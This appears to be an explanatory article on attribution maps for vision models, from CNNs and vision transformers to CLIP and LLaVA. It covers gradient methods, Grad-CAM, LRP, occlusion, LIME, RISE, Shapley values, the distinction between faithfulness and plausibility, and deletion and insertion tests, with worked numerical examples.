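# Explaining vision models, from convolutional networks to multi-modal transformers, and whether explanations make them more human-like

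## Vision models, attribution maps and the three claims made for them

A vision model is a program that takes an image, alone or with text, and returns an output such as a class label, a similarity score or a written answer. Training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model labelled a particular photograph "boat". Attribution methods partly explain such results by producing an attribution map, which gives each pixel, patch or word a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture, and much of the literature calls the result a saliency map.

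Researchers have hoped that these maps would help people judge when to trust a model, reveal faults earlier, and even make models see more as people do. Evaluating those hopes requires some knowledge of how the models work, because the architecture determines what a map can score and what it leaves out.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three values for red, green and blue. A convolutional network (CNN) slides filters across this grid, which are small blocks of weights, for example five by five for each colour. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid called a feature map. A further step usually sets negative sums to zero. If a filter's weights respond to vertical edges, its feature map has high values wherever the image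 has a vertical edge, because the network uses the same weights at every position.

The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps from the layer before. Pooling steps between layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small block. A value in a deep layer therefore depends on a wide area of the original image, and deep filters can respond to wheels or hulls, while early ones respond to edges. A typical classifier averages each of the last feature maps down to a single number and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The last feature maps keep a coarse layout of the image, which methods such as Grad-CAM use to trace a class score back to a region.

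A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats words (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 patches becomes a sequence of 196. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The results are tokens, the units a transformer processes. An extra token, the class token, starts with no image content and gathers information from the patches through the layers. The classifier computes its scores from this token alone.

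Tokens exchange information through attention, as defined in *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019). To update a token x using tokens y₁ … yₙ, the layer computes a matching score aⱼ between x and each yⱼ. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ), which are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼyⱼ. In self-attention, x is one of the y's, so every patch can use information from every other patch. Working versions first multiply the tokens by learned matrices and run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The model then adds the output to the token's previous value through a skip connection, and a small network processes each token separately.

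A CNN has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood structure built into every layer. A ViT, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Its attention weights cover only part of the computation, although they form a map over the patches that seems to provide a ready-made explanation. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) note in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of explanation methods for multimodal attention-based models, that skip connections carry a significant share of the information and that explanation research has largely neglected them.

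### Combining images with text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them. The joining mechanism matters most for attribution.

CLIP processes images and text separately and compares them only at the end. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. One encoder turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into a vector of the same length. The output is their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Training raised the similarity of true pairs and lowered that of mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo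 of a boat", and a softmax over the scaled similarities gives the class probabilities. The user can change the list of classes from one query to the next.

Other models mix words and image parts inside the network. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) puts both through a single transformer, so that self-attention runs over words and image regions jointly. Tan and Bansal's LXMERT first processes the sentence and the image in separate encoders, then links them by cross-attention, which lets words draw on image regions and vice versa. Both systems take their image tokens from an object detector, a separate network that proposes boxes around likely objects; LXMERT keeps 36 boxes per image. An attribution map over these tokens can score only boxes, so it cannot single out a stretch of water if the detector proposed no box for it.

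The design behind written answers feeds an image encoder into a language model. In LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, CLIP's vision transformer encodes the image, and a learned matrix converts the patch vectors to the same length as the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors then enter the sequence next to the user's question, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of an answer is a product:

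p(answer | image, question) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the image and the words already written, so a word late in the answer may depend little on the image. For example, after "a sailing boat on the", "water" is easy to guess without the image.

### What a map has to specify

Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied to a model after training, as opposed to models that produce explanations by design (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models*). They take a trained model and an image, and return a score for each part of the image. Some methods constrain these scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the class score f(x) backwards through the layers, in principle without gain or loss, so that the pixel scores Rₚ add up to it: f(x) = Σₚ Rₚ. A negative Rₚ marks a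 pixel that counted against the class. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) uses this method to compare two image classifiers.

The same model and image can yield many different maps, all of them correct, because a map depends on choices that it does not show. One of these choices is which output to explain. A photograph of a man in a boat has one map for "boat" and another for "person". With CLIP, the output is chosen by picking a caption, and with LLaVA, by picking a particular word of the answer.

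An attribution map also depends on the layer at which the scores are computed. Scores at the pixels give fine detail, while scores at the last feature maps of a CNN give a coarse map that has to be enlarged to fit the image. In a ViT, a token in a late layer also contains information from other patches, so a high score there may reflect more than the pixels of the token's own patch.

Readers most easily overlook the choice of alternative. An attribution measures the contribution of part of an image relative to something else, such as a grey square in its place or the evidence for a rival class. When CLIP compares an image with only two captions, the probability of "a photo of a boat" depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Water in the picture will probably count in favour of the boat if the other caption is "a photo of a car", but may count against it if the other caption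 is "a photo of a lake".

Even with all this settled, an attribution map shows where the evidence is in an image but not what it is. Fel (2025), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes this as the gap between "where" and "what". If the map highlights a patch of water, for example, it does not show whether the model relied on the colour, the ripples or the line of the horizon.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

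*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that the literature had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

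Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. Water predicts the label well because nearly all the boats in the training photographs are afloat. It is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. When the classifier correctly labels a boat, a map that highlights the hull and sail is plausible, since a person would point to the same parts, but unfaithful, since the classifier did not use them. A map that highlights the water is faithful, although it looks wrong. It is also more useful, because anyone who sees it can predict that the classifier will tend to miss a boat on a trailer and may report one in an empty stretch of sea. The hull map would give them no reason to expect these errors.

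The example comes from Bach and colleagues, who applied relevance propagation to a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image features in one long vector. Most of the relevance for "boat" fell on the water below the boat, whereas for the CNN in the same comparison, most of it fell on the boat itself. A map highlighting the hull could therefore be faithful to the CNN but would be unfaithful to the Fisher vector classifier, even though it would look equally sensible for both.

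Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this kind of problem that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They would therefore exclude human ratings from faithfulness tests, along with human-provided correct answers, which bring in expectations about what the model ought to do. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and so departs from it somewhere. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

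Measuring faithfulness without human judgement is harder. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open validation problem.

### Three claims that do not imply one another

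The case for explanations rests on three claims that are easy to confuse. The trust claim is that explanations which match human reasoning help people accept a model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, rather than simply trust the model more. The detection claim is that explanations expose a model's faults, including its use of shortcuts. The human-likeness claim is that a model becomes more human-like if developers train it with a penalty for differences between its attribution maps and human importance maps, which show the regions people marked as needed to recognise an object. Each claim needs its own evidence because it can be true even if the other two are false.

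Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a case in which explanations improve only trust. A system explains its decisions about a text by highlighting parts of it. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right decisions and fewer of the wrong ones. But the highlights do not reflect the model's reasoning, so a developer could not learn from them which cue the model relies on. They also have no bearing on whether the model resembles a person.

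The reverse is true of the water map. A developer who looks through a few hundred such maps will probably spot the shortcut. A harbour official who receives one map with one answer gains much less, because the map highlights the water whether the object is a real boat or a floating pontoon. The model is plainly not human-like in relying on this shortcut.

If a model did recognise boats much as people do, its attribution maps might highlight the hull both when it correctly labels a ferry and when it mistakes a distant barge for one. The maps would then give the user no reason to reject the error and the developer no sign of a fault. The model might also make the same mistakes people typically make, which are presumably the ones people are worst at catching.

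"Human-like" can describe either the explanation or the model. A human-like explanation is a map that resembles what a person would mark. A human-like model processes images as people do, or at least behaves as they do, for instance by making similar errors. Choosing an attribution method that favours whole objects, or smoothing the map until it covers one, can make the explanation more human-like without changing the model. Fel separates research that changes the model to bring it closer to human reasoning from research that improves the explanation so that it reveals more about the model as it is.

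Training on human importance maps changes the model, but the penalty acts only on the map, which shows only location. In Bach and colleagues' pictures of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's exact shape, while the CNN relied heavily on the outline. Both cues lie on the sheep, as would the region a person marks, so a coarse map could match the human one whichever cue the model used.

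## How attribution works in convolutional image classifiers

Researchers can explain a convolutional classifier's output by tracing a class score back through the layers that produced it, which requires the network's weights. Without the weights, they can still hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Both approaches were in use by 2013, and much of the later work fixes faults in earlier methods.

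### Gradient maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear classifier, which is easy to interpret. Its class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, so the size of wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i affects the score. A CNN is far from linear, but a linear function approximates its class score in a small neighbourhood of any given image. The weights of that function form the gradient of the score. Each weight, wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes as pixel i changes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives during training, computes all these weights in one backward pass. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value.

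The resulting map shows how sensitive the score is to a slight change in each pixel's brightness, which is narrower than how much the pixel contributes to the score. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for dropping the sign. The gradient for "ball" is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, so the sign mostly reflects the lighting. The sign is informative, however, for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset.

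Gradient maps are also noisy, with bright specks scattered over the whole picture. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues moved in tiny steps from one image to another that looked identical to a person. The network, Inception v3, classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. A CNN that sets negative values to zero is a patchwork of linear pieces, and its slope jumps wherever two pieces meet. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient map M over n noisy copies of the image:

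M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values. The maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the improvement by eye, on 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map is. Later measurements support part of the improvement. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on 1,000 images and eight networks, including the CNN ResNet-50. On that network, slight changes to the image altered the SmoothGrad map about a third as much as the plain gradient map (0.24 against 0.77 on their index). But the share of the map that fell on the object rose only from 44% to 46%, compared with 18% for a random map. The rest of the map may still reflect what the network used, since it may well have been using the background.

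According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the noise also pushes pixel values in some copies outside the valid range, darker than black or brighter than white, and these copies add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

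f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give the input no credit. Yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. The same thing happens in a classifier that has more evidence than it needs. If the hull, sail and mast together have raised the score for "boat" to its maximum, making the hull slightly fainter doesn't change the score.

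Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline image x′, usually black, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path runs through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance from baseline to input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

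This agreement holds for any network built from the usual components. The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference. Users can check whether their attributions add up to that difference and add more points if they don't.

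However, completeness fixes only the total, so a method that gave the entire difference to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add requirements, such as that an input the function ignores must receive zero and that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. Many paths from baseline to image meet these conditions, but only the straight line also guarantees equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. Later papers derived the method from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

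The assumption that matters most is the baseline. The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero for every pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore receives no attribution, however much the network depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, where a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background but the map never highlights the ball. The same multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map when the gradients contain no edge, which makes the map look sharper than the gradients it is based on.

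Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero for the class and contains no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this condition, but the two can give different maps. In one application, the researchers used integrated gradients with a black baseline on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but another baseline might give a different pattern.

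### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Another weakness of maps computed at the pixels is that they hardly depend on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain the classes "cat" and "dog" for a photograph containing both animals. They use guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and the two maps are almost identical. Class activation mapping and its successors stop at the last feature maps instead, where the spatial layout is coarse but the features are only a step or two from the class scores.

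Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applies to networks that end in average pooling followed by a single weighted sum. Let fₖ(x, y) be the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖ its weight for the class. Leaving out constants, the score is

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y) = Σₓ,ᵧ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

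The second form only changes the order of addition. Its inner sum, M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), gives a score for each position, and these scores add up to the class score. The map M is part of the network's own calculation, so it involves no approximation at this layer.

Many CNNs of the time had a different structure, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of several well-known networks with pooling and a single weighted sum, then retrained them. Accuracy fell by 1–2 percentage points in most cases. AlexNet's error rate on the top guess rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. Even when the loss in accuracy is small, the map explains the altered network rather than the original one its owner wanted to understand.

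Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining by using gradients to obtain the weights. For a class score y and feature maps Aᵏ with Z positions each, it computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ,ⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The weight αₖ is the average effect on the class score of raising feature map k at one position. If the network has the structure that CAM requires, the weights match CAM's up to a constant factor. The method also works for any other output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption.

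A small example shows what the last step does. Take two feature maps of two by two positions, A¹ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weights 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]

After the ReLU, the map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]], which shows support for the class at the top left and nothing elsewhere. The ReLU has removed the evidence against the class at the bottom right, which was as strong as the evidence for it at the top left. In a CAM-type network, the two would cancel to a score of zero. Software usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, which makes the top left appear at full intensity. An image in which the second feature map was empty would produce the same picture but a clearly positive score.

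Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features that support the class. Negative positions probably belong to other objects, and the maps located the target object less well without the ReLU. But the ReLU also removes evidence against the class, so it is a poor choice for a user who wants to know why a score is so low.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight regions that lowered the class score, a problem Draelos and Carin (2020) identified in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a network has a single feature map, [[1, 0], [0, 2]], and a final layer with a separate weight for each position, [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. The class score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and returns [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The bottom right has the highest value on the map, although it lowered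 the score by 2.

HiResCAM multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient, then sums across the maps. Here this gives [[3, 0], [0, −2]], the actual contribution of each position to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM recovers these contributions for every CNN whose last feature maps feed a single final layer. In CAM-type networks, where all positions in a feature map share a weight, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical maps.

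On photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, Grad-CAM's maps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one case, Grad-CAM's map was more plausible but less accurate than HiResCAM's. It suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM's map showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed.

Both methods produce coarse maps because the last feature maps are coarse. A 14-by-14 grid over a 224-by-224 image gives one score for each 16-by-16-pixel square, and the grid is often only 7 by 7. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image also wrongly implies that each value came only from the pixels directly beneath it.

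### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method used in the boat example, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes relevance back from the class score and keeps the total the same at every layer. This conservation rule is Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ, where j runs over the units of one layer and k over those of the layer above.

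The basic redistribution rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it. With aⱼ as the value of input j and wⱼₖ as its weight into unit k:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

If a unit has relevance 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. If they contributed 10 and −9.9 instead, the sum that each contribution is divided by is only 0.1, so they receive 100 and −99. These still add up to 1, but they would obscure everything else on the map.

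Researchers have proposed several fixes. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the inputs in the example receive 50 and −49.5, which violates conservation because half of the relevance disappears. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the αβ-rule, which distributes α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. In the same example, the inputs receive 1 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0, and 2 and −1 with α = 2 and β = 1.

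All four answers describe the same unit with the same inputs. Practitioners commonly use different rules in different layers. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main drawback of these variants is that users have to adjust or mix them for each dataset. A user who tries several combinations and keeps the one whose maps look most sensible is selecting for plausibility.

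Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The attributions can depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what it computes. Their example compares two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g return the same output for every input, and that output is 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. If the constants receive no attribution, the basic rule attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

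This difference should probably count as an error if the map is meant to help predict the model's behaviour on new images, since f and g behave identically. It may be acceptable if the map is meant to describe the internal computation, because the two networks apply the constant at different points.

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, and it gives each pixel a signed score. Because it divides up the classifier's whole output score instead of measuring a local slope, it can credit some features that a plain gradient would miss. However, it requires access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

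### Hiding parts of the image

Methods that hide parts of the image don't require access to the network's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested a classifier by covering portions of the input and recording how its output changed. Sliding a grey square across the whole image and running the network at each position produces an occlusion map, which scores each position by the drop in the class score.

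Occlusion is easy to understand but requires running the classifier many times, once for each position of the square. A 16-by-16 square that moves 4 pixels at a time over a 224-by-224 image has 53 × 53 = 2,809 positions. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion took 11 seconds per image on average, about 400 times as long as Grad-CAM.

Hiding one place at a time also misses redundant evidence. If a boat's name appears on both sides of the picture and either copy is enough for the network to identify the boat, covering one copy doesn't change the output. Both copies would score zero, even though the network depends on the name.

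LIME hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then creates random versions of the image in which some superpixels are grey, and runs the classifier on each. Finally it fits a simple model to the results. If z′ lists which superpixels are visible in version z, LIME chooses weights w that make the following sum small:

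Σ π(z) (f(z) − w · z′)²

The factor π(z) gives more influence to versions that resemble the original. Each superpixel's weight becomes its score, and LIME keeps a limited number of superpixels, ten in its photograph examples.

Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about 10 minutes in 2016. Nishankar and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per explanation in 2026, but the two figures are hard to compare because the hardware and settings differed.

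Ribeiro and colleagues describe two situations in which LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no choice of visible patches can explain the label, because the cue is the colour of the whole image. If the network responds to combinations of regions, a weighted sum of regions may fit its output badly, even for images close to the original. LIME can measure how well the weighted sum fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing that measurement to the user.

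RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, skips the fitting. It generates N random masks Mᵢ, each with the value 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it does not, and multiplies the image by each of them. The score of pixel p is

R(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p)

where E[M] is the average share of masks that leave a pixel visible. Put simply, R(p) is the average class probability over the masked images in which p can be seen. An irrelevant pixel therefore does not score zero. It scores about as high as the average masked image, and only the differences between pixels carry information.

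On ResNet-50, Nishankar and colleagues found that RISE produced by far the most diffuse maps of all the methods they compared, but slight changes to the image altered these maps only about a quarter as much as LIME's. RISE typically needs thousands of masks. Fel describes a related method that halves the computing time of earlier ones by spreading its masks more evenly than random sampling would. It scores regions with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for.

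These methods measure the network's actual response, which seems to give them an advantage over gradients, but they measure it on images unlike any the network was trained on. Covering the water in a photograph of a boat with a grey square hides the water but also adds four sharp edges, and the network may react to those. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise note that a score may fall simply because the network was never trained on anything similar.

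Filling the hidden area with black, a blur or the average colour changes the attribution scores but doesn't remove the problem, much as with a new baseline for integrated gradients. The size of the hidden area also involves a trade-off. Hiding a single small square keeps the image close to ordinary photographs but misses redundant evidence. Hiding half the image can reveal the redundancy, but it makes the image much less like those the network was trained on.

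### Shapley values

Methods that hide several regions need a rule for dividing the credit among them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation in a game, credits each region with its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear.

Suppose an image has two regions, the hull and the water, and the network gives the following probabilities for "boat":

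| Visible regions | Probability of "boat" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 |
| hull only | 0.5 |
| water only | 0.3 |
| both | 0.9 |

Adding the hull first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Adding it after the water raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The hull's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.5. The water adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference in probability between the full image and the empty one. Occlusion would assign 0.6 to the hull and 0.4 to the water, a total of 1.0, because it counts the benefit of having both regions together once for each region.

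With n regions, and F(S) as the output when only the regions in S are visible, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

where S runs over all sets of regions that do not contain i. Shapley values handle redundancy well. If either of two regions alone is enough for a probability of 0.9 and an image with neither scores 0, each region receives 0.45, where occlusion would give both zero.

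Attribution methods can divide credit between inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire straight path from baseline to input, so only changes in x₁ affect the output. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective.

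An exact calculation requires the model's output for every possible set of visible regions, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n regions. For 64 regions, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs. Software therefore samples random orders of the regions, each of which takes about n runs. Many of the sets in these orders contain only a few scattered regions on an empty background, so the difficulty with unfamiliar images is most severe here.

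### Searching for the regions that matter

Recent work searches directly for regions that are sufficient for the prediction instead of dividing credit for it. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 64 regions and builds on an existing greedy search. The search starts from an empty image. At each step, it tries every remaining region and adds the one that raises the class probability most, until all the regions are ranked. The number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of regions, and averaged about 4,080 per image for the CNN ResNet-101. PhaseWin, a faster version, needed about 1,750 but produced somewhat worse rankings.

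A greedy search can go wrong at the first step. If the bow and the mast raise the probability much only when they appear together, the search may choose a stretch of water first. TRACE, the method Gu and colleagues propose, searches for a good combination from the start. The user chooses the number of regions, k. TRACE draws random sets of k regions, runs the network on each, keeps the best-scoring sets and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. The best set it finds can serve as the explanation or as the starting point for a greedy ranking of all the regions.

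Gu and colleagues evaluated the rankings mainly by insertion, which restores regions in ranked order and averages the class probability along the way. On their set of correct ResNet-101 predictions, starting from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of runs to about 3,730. It did slightly worse on the reverse test, which deletes the highest-ranked regions first. The average remaining probability, where lower is better, was 0.142 instead of 0.130. Regions that are sufficient for a prediction are not always necessary for it, as expected when a network has redundant evidence.

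The gain on this CNN is small, although the same paper reports larger ones for other models. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the search maximises the class probability on partly hidden images and the insertion score measures almost the same thing. A search over thousands of masks may also find some to which the network responds strongly for reasons unrelated to the original photograph. With TRACE, the user has to choose k in advance, two runs can return different sets, and the search is not guaranteed to find the best possible set.

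### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method requires and delivers. The times are averages from Nishankar and colleagues over eight networks, seven of them transformers, and only large differences are meaningful. SmoothGrad, for instance, was measured as faster than computing a single gradient, even though it averages many. Class-specificity is how clearly the maps for two classes in the same image differ. Methods that hide regions do well on it because they record the chosen class's score directly, while in maps computed at the pixels, noise tends to obscure the difference.

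| Method | Access needed | Cost per map | Measured time | Resolution | Class-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradients | 1 backward pass | 32 ms | pixel | weak |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | about 50 backward passes | 21 ms | pixel | somewhat better |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20–300 backward passes | 480 ms | pixel | weak to moderate |
| CAM | last feature maps, special structure | 1 forward pass | not measured | coarse grid | strong |
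| Grad-CAM | feature maps and gradients | 1 forward, 1 partial backward pass | 27 ms | coarse grid | strong |
| LRP | all layers | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | not measured on CNNs | pixel | varies with the rule |
| Occlusion | outputs only | hundreds to thousands of runs | 11,011 ms | size of the square | strong |
| LIME | outputs only | up to thousands of runs | 1,488 ms | superpixel | strong |
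| RISE | outputs only | thousands of runs | 670 ms | smooth, diffuse | moderate to strong |
| Shapley values | outputs only | about n runs per sampled order | not measured | region | strong |
| Region search | outputs only | about 1,500–4,100 runs | not measured | region | strong |

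## How to test whether an attribution map is faithful to the model

Ordinary photographs have no correct attribution map to test against, because nobody knows which parts of a picture a network used. Jacovi and Goldberg explained why a person's judgement of what ought to matter cannot replace such a map.

Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by changing the image, the network or the training data and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the map were faithful.

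### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test hides parts of the image in order of their attribution, highest first, and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the score should rise early. The area under the curve of scores summarizes each test, and it should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

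Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing water, hull, sky and shore. One attribution method ranks them in that order, and another ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The score for "boat" falls as follows:

| Patches hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shore first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The area is the average of the four midpoints between neighbouring scores. The water-first ranking gives (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.29, and the shore-first ranking gives (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.15) / 4 ≈ 0.56. Water-first is better on this test, although a person would probably have put the hull first.

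Restoring the patches water-first produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as hiding them shore-first. The insertion score is therefore 0.56 for the water-first ranking and 0.29 for the shore-first ranking. The pictures match only if both tests hide patches in the same way, and they usually don't. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the standard practice of setting pixels to zero for deletion and blurring them for insertion.

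A good result shows that the highest-ranked parts affect the score on partly hidden images. It doesn't validate the sizes of the attributions, because the test uses only their order. There may also be no single order that is best at every step. Møller and colleagues' analysis requires the best set of n parts to lie within the best set of n + 1, which isn't always true, as the earlier example of the bow and the mast shows.

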